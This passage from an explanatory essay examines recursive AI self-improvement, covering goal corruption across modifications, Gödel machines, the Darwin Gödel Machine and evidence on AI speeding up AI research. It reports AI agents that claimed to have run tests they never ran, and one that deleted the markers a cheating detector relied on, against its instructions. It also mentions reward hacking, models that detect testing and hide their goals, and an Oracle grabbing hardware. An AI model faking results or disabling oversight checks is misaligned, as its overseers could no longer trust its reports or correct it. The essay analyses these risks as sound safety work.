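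Yudkowsky did not explain why he expected a billion modifications. An AI that makes small edits to its own code might make that many, but one that has to train a new model for a month each time would make only 120 changes in ten years. Each of those changes would be much bigger, so p would probably be higher. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, warned that an alignment technique (a method for giving an AI the intended goals) that is 99.9% accurate falls to roughly 95% after 50 generations and around 60% after 500, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*. The formula gives the same results when p is one in a thousand.

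### Correlated and shrinking risks

A commenter in the 2013 thread objected that the risks of successive modifications can't be independent. Either the AI's way of modifying itself has a flaw that keeps corrupting its goals, or it doesn't. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a flaw that spoils one modification in ten. The total risk then never exceeds 50%, however many modifications the AI makes, because there is a 50% chance that it has no such flaw.

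Each successful modification would also be evidence that the flaw doesn't exist. If the first ten modifications go well, the chance that it exists falls from 50% to about 26%, and after fifty it is about 0.5%. But if the flaw spoils only one modification in a million, fifty successes provide almost no evidence. Somebody must also be able to tell whether a modification went well. The commenter assumed that Yudkowsky knew all this and was worried about designs in which every change brings a new risk.

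The risk at each step might also shrink as the AI becomes more capable, because it could check each change more thoroughly. If the risk at step k is 0.01/k², it is 1% at the first step, 0.25% at the second and 0.01% at the tenth. These risks never add up to more than about 1.6%, however long the process lasts, so the goals have about a 98% chance of surviving forever. In general, if the risks are independent and none of them is 100%, the goals have a chance above zero of surviving forever whenever the sum of the risks is finite.

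If the risk at step k falls more slowly, as 0.01/k, the sum of the risks grows without limit and the goals are certain to fail eventually. They would still have about an 81% chance of surviving a billion steps.

The commenter who suggested that the risk might shrink with each improvement did not think this would happen by itself, because something has to make the AI check more carefully as it improves. An AI might instead accept a risk of one in ten billion every time it improves itself, because further checks would take computing power that it could use for something else.

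### Repair

Yudkowsky's formula counts a single corruption as a permanent failure. Another commenter replied that a bug in an intelligent system is unlikely to last through a billion modifications without anyone fixing it. If the first design doesn't solve the problem, the fourth or the tenth might.

A simple model shows how much repair can help. At each step, a sound version has a 1% chance of becoming faulty, and a faulty version has a 20% chance of becoming sound again. In the long run, faults must appear as often as they disappear. If f is the share of steps at which the system is faulty, then 0.01 × (1 − f) = 0.2 × f, so f is 0.01/0.21, or about 5%. Without repair, the system would almost certainly be faulty after a few hundred steps. The table shows the results for other repair rates, assuming the system starts sound and the chance of a new fault stays at 1%.

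| Chance of repair at each step | Chance of being faulty after 100 steps | Share of steps faulty in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 5% |
| 1% | 43% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 61% | 91% |
| None | 63% | 100% |

The model assumes that repair always remains possible. At the 20% rate, a fault lasts about five steps on average, and a system pursuing the wrong goal might use that time to make the fault permanent, such as by disabling the test that would have exposed it. If that can happen, repair slows the accumulation of faults but doesn't stop it. With a 1% chance of it at each faulty step, more than a third of systems will be permanently faulty after 1,000 steps and about 99% after 10,000.

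Correcting errors also requires a standard to judge them by. One commenter in the thread thought that a half-built AI might well stumble into becoming an effective agent, since versions that fail to get anything done would drop out. But the commenter saw no similar reason for it to end up with the particular goal its makers wanted. An AI that becomes bad at arithmetic keeps getting wrong answers, which gives it a reason to fix the problem, but an AI whose goal has changed can succeed at the new goal, so failure wouldn't prompt it to restore the old one.

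### Which faults get noticed

Capability faults are therefore much more likely to be repaired than goal faults. If a change makes an AI worse at programming, its next test score falls, and its makers can return to the previous version. A change to its goal may leave the score the same, or raise it if the AI has learned to cheat, as some leading models have. In the table, capability faults might belong in the top row and goal faults near the bottom.

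When an AI does its own checking, a fault in the checker can keep errors from being corrected. A spell checker with a misspelt word in its dictionary accepts the misspelling and marks the correct spelling as an error, and running it again doesn't help. Someone in the 2013 thread similarly argued that a bug in the code a self-improving AI uses to decide what to change may cause it to label bugs wrongly, and it might then introduce more.

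An agent will usually try to keep its final goal, so an AI with sound goals has a reason to look for bugs that could accidentally change them. One commenter called such an AI "our ally" for this reason. But if a change slips through, the AI has the same reason to protect its new goal, and it is no longer its makers' ally. A messy AI that doesn't pursue any goal very consistently might not look for these bugs or protect a changed goal.

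Another suggestion was to put the goal in read-only memory. The AI could then imagine what it would do with a different goal, but it would still judge every plan by the original one. Critics replied that a capable AI could write a new program without this restriction and run that instead. It might also do so by accident, if one of the many programs it writes for its own use starts to act like a separate mind with its own goals. Read-only memory would also preserve any mistake in the original goal.

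People can watch for signs of trouble from outside. Yudkowsky thought an alarm should make a project abandon its approach, but he expected careless teams to fix the problem they had found and then announce that the AI was back on track. If the alarm detects only some goal faults, fixing those leaves the undetected ones in place.

Experiments have shown that AI can repair some goal faults, as long as a test for them exists. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI systems propose training methods and data to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and flattery, without making the trained model less capable. The best methods significantly reduced all ten, and the improvement carried over to a test that the AI systems had not used. This is good evidence that the chance of repair can be high, even when AI does much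 of the work. But Chen and colleagues chose failures that public tests could already measure. Clark pointed out that AI models can often detect when they are being tested, and that a model's good scores could hide its real goals.

### Proving that a change is safe

Testing can't easily show that a risk is as small as Yudkowsky's argument requires. If a program passes n independent tests without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below one in a billion would take about three billion tests without a failure, whereas a proof can cover every case at once.

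Yudkowsky hoped that an AI could prove its changes correct because they would happen on a computer chip, which is highly predictable. The proof method could still be wrong, but all the changes share that risk, so it doesn't grow with each one. If the method has a 1% chance of containing a fatal error, the risk from that source is 1% whether the AI makes ten changes or a billion. But the chance of an error in a proof can be higher than it looks. A cryptography researcher in the thread described a theorem from a major peer-reviewed journal that turned out to be false when a student tried to implement it.

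The best-known design for an AI that proves its own improvements is the Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber named after the logician Kurt Gödel. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that works on its tasks with an ordinary method while another part of the same program searches for proofs. Its starting assumptions include exact descriptions of its hardware, its own code and its utility function, a formula for how good each outcome is. It improves itself as follows:

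1. It generates a possible rewrite of its code, along with an attempted proof.
2. The proof has to show that making the rewrite now leads to higher utility than leaving the code as it is.
3. If the proof succeeds, the machine makes the rewrite, which may replace any part of the program, including the part that searches for proofs.
4. Otherwise it continues searching.

The machine accepts a change to its code only if it can prove that making the change now is better than keeping the current code and looking for a better rewrite later. The proof must also account for all the later changes that the rewrite makes possible. The machine may even rewrite its utility function, but only if it can prove that doing so is an improvement according to the current one. A series of small, unexamined changes therefore can't introduce a fault into its goals.

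The machine has to ignore every improvement it can't prove. Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so some useful rewrites may be out of reach even with unlimited computing power. With limited power, the machine will miss many more. Schmidhuber recognised that real hardware makes errors, so the machine could only show that a statement is true with some probability. That brings back a small risk at each step, although careful engineering might make it extremely small.

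A proof also doesn't correct a utility function that was wrong from the beginning. Schmidhuber mentions a machine that gets the most reward by activating its own pleasure centre over and over as fast as possible. It may then delete most of its slower software, including the search for proofs. The deletion is an improvement according to its utility function, but it ends the machine's self-improvement.

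### Alexander's theorem

If an AI insisted on complete confidence in each successor, it might not be able to build a more intelligent one. Alexander (2019), in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, proved a theorem that gives some support to this idea. The theorem is about agents that only state mathematical facts. One agent *totally endorses* another if it knows how to compute everything the other knows and knows that the other is never wrong.

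Alexander measured an agent's intelligence with ordinals, which extend the counting numbers past infinity. After 0, 1, 2 and so on comes ω, the first infinite ordinal, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and further ones without end. A computer program can represent an ordinal by listing programs for smaller ones. An agent's intelligence is the smallest ordinal greater than all those that it can recognise from such programs. If A totally endorses B, then A must be more intelligent by this measure:

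1. A knows how to compute what B knows, so A can write a program that lists every ordinal B recognises.
2. A knows that B is never wrong, so it knows that everything on the list really is an ordinal.
3. A therefore recognises its own program as representing an ordinal larger than any on the list.
4. B does not recognise an ordinal that large, because the list already contains all those it does.

A machine's designer would normally know its code and want it to believe only true mathematics. Alexander argued that such a designer would totally endorse the machine and be more intelligent than it, so no explosion could begin. Even if we reject his measure of intelligence, a chain of agents that each totally endorse the next cannot go on forever, because a decreasing series of ordinals always ends. But the chain can have any finite length, since a series that starts at ω can drop to a number as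 large as we like, such as a million, and then count down by ones.

The assumptions are very strong. The agents have unlimited time to think, know every logical consequence of what they know, and receive no information from outside. The measure also ignores speed, so an AI that proved the same theorems a thousand times faster would count as no more intelligent. Most importantly, real designers don't totally endorse what they build. The makers of a language model have all its code and parameters, but they can't prove that it is always right about mathematics, and it often isn't. Alexander accepted an exception for two designers who each write half of a machine and keep their half secret from the other, because then neither knows all of its code.

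He concluded that an explosion is "not a foregone conclusion", which is a reasonable reading of the theorem. The theorem doesn't show that an AI can't build a better AI, but it suggests that an AI might have to do so without being completely certain about what it is building, so some risk of error would remain at each step. A Gödel machine may not need to fully endorse its new version, especially when the change is small. Schmidhuber expected that limited rewrites would often be easier to justify than complete ones.

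### The Darwin Gödel Machine

According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), nobody had a feasible way to build a self-rewriting system like the Gödel machine until powerful language-model agents arrived. The practical versions dropped the requirement to prove that a change will help before making it. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) thought such proofs were impossible in practice for most changes to an AI. For example, giving a programming agent another tool may help with one model but confuse another. Their system tests each change instead.

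The system starts with one simple programming agent, a language model with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. At each step, the system picks an agent from an archive. That agent reads its own test records, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code to make a new agent. The system then tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code. Agents with high scores and few descendants are the most likely to be picked, but every agent in the archive has some chance.

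After 80 steps, the best agent solved 50% of the test problems from SWE-bench, a collection of real software tasks, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, a separate run raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves better editing tools and learned to try a problem several times and choose the best attempt. The changes also worked with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model that the system had not used during the run. With that model, the first agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench problems and the best agent solved 59.5%.

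These results support the view that errors get corrected. The accumulation formula describes a single line of versions in which each mistake passes to the next, whereas an archive lets the system return to an earlier version and branch off again. In a comparison run without the archive, a bad change made later improvements harder. In the full system, the line that led to the best agent got worse twice, at steps 4 and 56, and recovered both times. In another comparison, the first agent made all the changes to later ones. Performance improved early on, but the gains soon tapered off, which suggests that better agents were also better at making improvements.

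All the mistakes the system recovered from in these runs were capability faults, which show up as lower scores. The underlying language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet during self-modification, also stayed the same. The agents changed the tools and procedures around it but could not change any goals or habits it had acquired in training. Zhang and colleagues left retraining the model for future work. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks.

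A smaller experiment in the same paper tested something much closer to a goal fault. When the language model had to handle a very long text, it sometimes wrote that it had run a program's tests and that they had all passed, although it had run nothing. Zhang and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine to reduce this. Their code inserted special markers whenever the model really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was faking, and the agent lost points from a maximum score of 2.

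Over 150 steps, one agent scored 1.67 out of 2 without cheating, partly through a procedure that removed invented results from the text. Another scored 2 after two changes. It had deleted the code that inserted the markers the detector looked for, despite an instruction not to change them, so the model could go on inventing results undetected. The agents could not see the detector's code while they modified themselves. Zhang and colleagues report that this kind of cheating happened more often when agents could see it.

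The cheating agent had the best score in the archive. Since the system favours high scorers, this agent would have been more likely than the honest one to produce descendants, other things being equal, whereas a capability fault makes an agent less likely to be chosen. Cheating can therefore become more common as the search continues, as with the reward hacking in AlphaEvolve. Zhang and colleagues warn that the loop could amplify misalignment over generations if the tests don't measure everything people care about. They found no malicious behaviour, and they could identify the cheating because they had a record of every change.

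### Follow-ups in 2026

Later systems change more of the improvement process. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed procedure written by people turned each agent's test results into a suggestion for what to improve. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let the agents rewrite that procedure too. Their system did about as well as its predecessor at programming and much better at judging research papers and designing rewards for robots. Its agents also added a lasting memory and a way to track their own performance. An improvement procedure developed on the paper and robot tasks helped in a new task, grading solutions to difficult mathematics problems.

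If agents can get better at tracking their performance, they may also get better at finding their capability faults, so the chance of repair could rise as the system improves. But the researchers say they have not yet shown self-accelerating improvement. The language models again stayed fixed, and so did the tests.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine changes how the system chooses agents by guiding the search with the performance of a clade, meaning an agent and all its descendants, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). Judging agents this way could reveal a change that helps at first but makes later improvements harder. It is less likely to reveal an agent that cheats, because the agent's descendants may inherit the cheat and score well on the same test.

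In all of these systems, the agents' ability to change themselves has grown faster than anyone's ability to check their goals. In the main experiments in *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues did not let agents change the tests or the rule for choosing agents, although they say that a fully self-referential system should in principle be able to change both. In such a system, an agent like the one that deleted the markers could also rewrite the test. The 2025 paper suggests keeping one part of the system unmodifiable and letting it evaluate the rest and stop it. Agents could not tamper with this evaluator, but it would still miss any fault in their goals that its makers had not thought to test for.

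## How reliable AI must be at AI research to speed it up

An AI can be wrong much of the time and still speed up research, as long as its successes save people more time than checking its work takes. Whether they do depends on both the kind of task and the AI.

### When an unreliable assistant saves time

Suppose a task takes a researcher h hours. She gives it to an AI that succeeds with probability s, then spends c hours checking the result. If the AI has failed, she does the task herself. On average, the task now takes her

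c + (1 − s) × h hours.

An AI saves a researcher time on average if checking its work takes less time than its success rate multiplied by the time she would need to do the task herself. Suppose a task would take her eight hours, the AI succeeds half the time, and she does the task herself when it fails. With one hour of checking, she spends an average of five hours on the task. With five hours of checking, the average rises to nine, so she would do better to work alone. An AI that succeeds only 10% of the time still saves her time on this task if she can check its work in under 48 minutes.

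She could also ask the AI to try again after each failure. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability s, she needs 1/s of them on average. With a 50% success rate and an hour to check each attempt, the eight-hour task takes her two hours on average. But an AI that failed because it lacks some ability will probably fail again, and each failed attempt adds another hour of checking.

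The formula assumes that she notices every failure. Suppose she misses one failure in ten, and each one she misses takes 40 hours to fix later. Her average with an hour of checking then rises from 5 hours to 6.6, so using the AI is still worthwhile. If each missed failure takes 100 hours to fix, the average is 9.6 hours and the AI slows her down. A mistake can easily take that long to fix in research, where other people build on the result before anyone finds the error.

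Checking also limits how much a better AI can help. In the example with repeated attempts, the researcher does four times as much work as she would alone. An AI that never failed would only double that if she kept spending an hour checking each attempt. Anthropic ran into this limit in 2026, when human review became the constraint as its AI model, Claude, produced more code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. To get past this limit, people have to either check less, which is risky with a minimally reliable AGI, or find an automatic checker.

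### Time horizons

An AI's success rate usually falls as tasks get longer, so METR's time horizons, the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, depend heavily on the rate chosen. When METR tested Claude Opus 4.5 on its original set of tasks in late 2025, the 50% horizon was about 4 hours 49 minutes, a record at the time. The 80% horizon was 27 minutes, about the same as for older models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

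METR estimates its horizons by fitting an S-shaped curve to the results. The table shows the success rates for other task lengths implied by a standard curve of this kind through those two points. It also shows the longest check that would be worth making.

| Time a skilled person needs | Chance that the AI succeeds | Longest worthwhile check |
|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% | 22 minutes |
| 1 hour | 71% | 43 minutes |
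| 8 hours | 43% | 3.4 hours |
| 40 hours | 22% | 9 hours |

The last row extrapolates well beyond what the test could measure. But the table shows that a long task can be worth delegating even when the AI will probably fail, because a success saves so much time. This holds only if checking the work doesn't take proportionally longer. Measuring whether a program runs faster may take ten minutes whether writing it took a day or a month, but judging a new theory of why a training method works may take nearly as long as developing it.

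The gap between the two horizons also suggests why the model failed. If it had the same chance of making a mistake in every minute of work, an 80% horizon of 27 minutes would mean a 50% horizon of about 84 minutes, but the measured one was more than three times as long. The model was probably unable to do some of the short tasks and quite good at some of the long ones. A researcher who learns which tasks it does well can therefore get more use from it than the averages suggest.

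The test can't reliably measure more recent models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, near the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. METR's later figures for GPT-5.6 Sol were not robust because the model cheated.

The trend in the horizon is clearer than its latest values. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, note that the horizon at first doubled about every seven months and has doubled about every three months since 2024. If this continued, by mid-2028 AI would complete tasks that take a person several months. They call such extrapolations tentative. With a 50% horizon of several months, AI would still fail half of those tasks, and someone might have to check months of work to find out which ones had failed.

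Good results on tests don't always carry over to ordinary work. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* listed a trial of six models on real tasks from the research group's work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on its index of AI capabilities. An assistant can save time without meeting that standard, but someone still has to check its work.

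### How much AI research AI does

Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. In September it said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), meaning that Claude completes the work itself with only high-level human supervision. The 26% figure is for August, up from about 1% in March. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and nobody outside the company has confirmed them.

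The share of the work that Claude leads, 26%, is not itself a measure of how much faster research goes. If that work used to take 26% of people's time and now took none, research would go at most 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with the rest, or smaller, because people still supervise the work it leads.

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that, under human direction, carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to OpenAI's measurements, people had to step in during more than half of its successful tasks of four to eight hours. The system can still save a lot of time if the help takes ten minutes, but counting tasks that needed help as successes makes it look more independent than it is.

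Research needs judgement as well as engineering, and AI seems weaker at judgement. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The study covers only two cases, and stronger models have come out since. It is still a useful test because the judges had already spent months on the same questions and knew what a good answer would look like.

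There are some signs of progress in judgement too. According to gentic.news's summary of Anthropic's June report, the company compared the next step its models chose in research sessions with the step a person had chosen. The best model's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Chan and colleagues also mention an automated system that came up with research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a conference workshop, where standards can be lower than at the main event.

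### From faster researchers to faster progress

Speeding up one part of a researcher's job raises their total output by less than the speedup itself. In a July note, METR (2026) estimated how much an eightfold increase in code would raise the output of researchers who used to spend half their time coding. In a simple economic model, their output rises by a factor of 8 to the power of 0.5, or about 2.8. If AI mostly speeds up the less important code, the factor is 2.3 to 2.7. These figures assume that the new code is as useful as the old, but AI might just write more lines to do the same job.

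Asking researchers how much faster they work is even less reliable. According to gentic.news, the median answer in a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much. One problem is that people use AI for tasks they would not otherwise have thought worth doing, as METR (2026) described in a survey published in May. A researcher who has an AI draw 20 charts in an hour may feel she has done a week's work, although she would have drawn only two of them by hand.

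In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR also criticised the company's argument for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it can do all of the work itself.

An experiment would normally be better evidence than a survey, but experiments have become hard to run. METR had been timing software developers on tasks with and without AI. By February 2026, it considered the data from its latest experiment unreliable, mainly because more developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI (METR, 2026). Those who gain most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, so the experiment would underestimate how much AI speeds up developers.

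Making a company's researchers faster also doesn't speed up its progress by the same factor, since experiments take as long as before and use the same chips. People disagree about how much faster researchers would have to work to double the pace of progress. Anthropic estimated in spring 2026 that doubling the pace would take about ten times the productivity gain it was seeing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes this to mean speeding up researchers about 40 times, which it says would much more than double progress. It guesses that a speedup of about five times would be enough.

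### Whether AI progress has sped up

Researchers can also measure the effect by checking whether AI models are improving faster than before. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures. Epoch attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Progress can therefore accelerate because of a new idea, without a loop in which AI improves AI.

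In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but still short of a doubling. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate of the speed-up was just below 2 times. The company thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated from one of the main indicators in the private report that progress was 1.97 times as fast. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the company's July models was low. It also thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

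The most thorough outside investigation so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November. METR staff spent about eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing its researchers. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

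The estimate relies largely on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes METR's finding that the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That figure depends partly on results for models Anthropic had not released, and an earlier estimate that left out the newest of them was 1.7.

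METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not cause the acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR guessed that about 80% of the acceleration came from using AI, but said this was very uncertain. By that guess, if the pace went from 1 to 2, AI would account for about 0.8 of the increase and other causes for 0.2.

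There are good reasons to doubt the exact figure. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, and AI performance on these might improve faster than research ability in general. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9 times. Including models from every developer gave 1.4.

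Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster. METR itself said that the public had to rely on its judgement more than it would like. It also gave little weight to staff polls in which people estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, the figure given in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

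Despite these doubts, this is the best evidence that AI can speed up AI research while people still have to supervise it. METR found that the gains came mainly from AI assisting researchers. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR understood AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without help, although Anthropic's researchers saw early signs of such contributions. If the estimate is roughly right, speeding up research requires much less reliability than doing it alone.

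A doubled pace is still far from an explosion. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham and colleagues consider a stricter condition they call self-sustaining acceleration, where AI can keep speeding up its own progress even if human labour and training compute stop growing. Anthropic's compute has kept growing, so its faster progress doesn't show that this condition holds. Chan and colleagues, who cite this analysis, say that the gains from automation have not reached the necessary level but that newer systems are probably approaching it.

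### Returns to research effort

If AI did all the research, each improvement would in effect add more researchers. But improvements also tend to get harder to find. Economists compare the two effects with a number called the returns to research effort, or r. Chan and colleagues write A for the quality of AI software and E for the amount of research effort, and assume that

rate of increase of A = A^(1−β) × E^λ.

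Here λ measures how much extra researchers add. It is 1 if twice as many researchers make twice as much progress, and lower if some of them duplicate one another's work. The other number, β, measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as the software gets better.

With full automation, E grows in proportion to A, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. The percentage growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β). As the software improves, this rate rises if r = λ/β is above 1, stays constant if r is 1, and falls if r is below 1.

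Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r from the history of three areas of AI research, and their central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. Chan and colleagues used the averages from that work, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, to calculate how fast progress could become:

1. Each doubling of A multiplies its growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31.
2. Each doubling therefore takes about 76% as long as the one before.
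3. Better software alone now doubles the efficiency of training about every 4.5 months. If the first doubling takes that long, the next take about 3.4 months, 2.6 months and so on.
4. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. A year's worth of progress at today's pace then takes about five weeks.

If the doublings kept getting shorter in this way, infinitely many would occur within about 19 months. That is impossible, so the formula must fail at some point, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. The formula also assumes full automation as its starting point, which no company has reached.

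The estimates of r are very uncertain. Their 90% intervals run from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21, so only one lies entirely above 1. With λ at 0.7 and β at 1, for example, AI would keep improving but more and more slowly, with successive doublings taking 4.5 months, 5.5 months, 6.8 months and so on.

Estimates of r from historical data could also be too high or too low. Computing power grew rapidly over the same period, and some of the progress credited to better software may have come from that growth, which would make the estimates too high. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make them too low.

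In the same model, suppose the AI researchers fail half the time and an automatic checker discards all their failures using negligible resources. Useful effort then halves, and with λ at 1.40 the growth rate falls to about 38% of its former value. Tenfold acceleration takes about 45 months instead of 17. But r stays the same, because it depends only on λ and β. A steady rate of failure therefore delays the explosion without preventing it, provided that something catches the failures.

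### Benthall's case against an explosion

Sceptics had already asked whether improvements would get harder too quickly to allow an explosion. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2015) started from Bostrom's formula, in which intelligence grows at a rate equal to optimisation power (the effort that goes into improving the system) divided by recalcitrance (how hard the system is to improve). If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays the same, intelligence grows exponentially. But if recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, intelligence grows by a constant amount each year, and there is no explosion.

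In the later model, constant yearly gains mean that β is larger than λ by 1. With λ at 1.40, r would be about 0.58. Only one of the three intervals for r extends that low, so the evidence is against growth this slow but doesn't exclude it. Growth could also be much faster than in Benthall's example and still fall short of an explosion.

Benthall focused on prediction, which he considered an essential part of intelligence. He concluded that rewriting its own software would not take an AI very far unless it also got better hardware and data. He reasoned that an AI can make its calculations more accurate only until they are perfect, and faster only up to the limit of its hardware. It also can't improve its starting assumptions without evidence, and it has to interact with the world to get new evidence.

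The limits he described are real, but we can't tell from them how close present systems are to reaching them. If software alone is still doubling training efficiency every 4.5 months, there was plenty of room for improvement when he wrote. Data is also quicker to collect in AI research than in many other subjects. An AI studying biology may have to wait weeks for cells to grow, whereas an AI studying training methods can run an experiment on a computer and measure the result.

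### What could hold back automated research

Those experiments need chips, however. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (the short pieces of text that language models produce) a day. An AI uses about 500,000 tokens to do a day of a researcher's work, so this is the equivalent of 20 million researchers. The true figure could be ten times higher or lower, and the estimate assumes AI that is as good as a human expert and costs no more to run than today's. But 20 million researchers sharing the chips that a few thousand use now would each have very little computing power for experiments.

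Whether this would stop an explosion depends on how large the experiments have to be. If they must grow in proportion to the largest models, the limited data available suggest that better software alone could not cause an explosion. But the AI researchers could do much more with the same chips if small experiments can predict what will work in large models. There is some evidence that they can, though a method that works in a small model sometimes fails in a large one.

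Data could also run short. The supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to sustain even the present pace after 2028. In mathematics and programming, models can generate their own practice problems and learn from whether their answers pass a quick test. Many other subjects have no such test.

Training time is also a problem, because training a leading model can take three months or more, but at the tenfold pace a year's progress is supposed to take five weeks. Most of the improvements would have to come from changing an already trained model or from much shorter training runs. Chan and colleagues think both are possible but don't know how much improvement they can produce.

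METR saw no significant evidence that algorithms, compute or data would stop Anthropic's models from improving over the next 12 months. It was not confident in this, because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation.

The remaining obstacle is work that AI can't do or that people won't let it do alone. If that work makes up 5% of the time research takes now, progress can be at most 20 times as fast, even if AI does everything else instantly. Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical result that an explosion could still happen if AI took over the remaining tasks quickly enough, in both hardware and software research. If an AGI were only minimally reliable, checking its work would be one of the last tasks people handed over to AI.

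## Whether an answer-only AI could still start an intelligence explosion

In May 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested to Jaan Tallinn that an AI might be much less dangerous if it left every action to people. Tallinn was a programmer who had helped create Skype and donated to the Singularity Institute. Karnofsky asked why a computer that could calculate what the world would look like after each possible action should do anything more than report the results.

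### Reporting instead of acting

Tallinn replied that the calculation itself would have to be safe. In the published phone call and emails (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011), his extreme example was an Oracle that turns the whole planet into computing hardware to produce or test an answer. He later suggested asking anyone who designs an Oracle what it will do when given a really hard question, such as whether a certain program will ever stop running. If more computing power would help, the designer should be able to explain what prevents the Oracle from acquiring it.

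Karnofsky thought Tallinn had the wrong kind of program in mind. Computers overtook people at arithmetic practically overnight, he said, by following rules that people understood, and they never had to rewrite their own code. If researchers came to understand prediction equally well, they could write a program that predicts better than any person. He sketched how it would work:

1. The user states a goal.
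2. The program goes through the possible actions and predicts the outcome of each from a fixed set of data.
3. It scores each outcome against the goal.
4. It displays the action with the best score and explains the likely consequences.

Karnofsky's example of such an AI was Google Maps, which suggests a route but doesn't drive the car. He could see no step at which such a program would try to get more hardware. Tallinn worried about the second step. Karnofsky had defined the program as an AGI, so the word "predicts" covered nearly all the difficulty of building one.

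Tallinn also thought the arrangement was unstable. If the Oracle couldn't predict the effects of changes to its own code, it would not be much more capable than its makers. If it could, somebody might connect it to a short "master" program that repeatedly queries the Oracle for a better version of its code and installs each one.

Karnofsky doubted that this would be the obvious thing to do. He argued that human prediction came from millions of years of trial and error, so even a very intelligent program might be unable to improve on it without long experiments in the real world. The owner of such an Oracle could also ask for medical advances or weapons straight away, without risking changes to it. But he did expect developers to ask an early AGI for ways to improve itself and then consider its suggestions. He regarded this as clearly safe, but it would already be a loop in which AI helps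 to improve AI.

By the end, Tallinn gave less than a 10% chance that the first AGI would be an Oracle like this, have no side effects, and not be used to build another kind of AGI, mainly because too many things had to be true at once. Kruel used the same reasoning against an intelligence explosion, and it has the same weakness here, because the conditions are connected. A team careful enough to build an Oracle without side effects would probably also be careful about what it built next.

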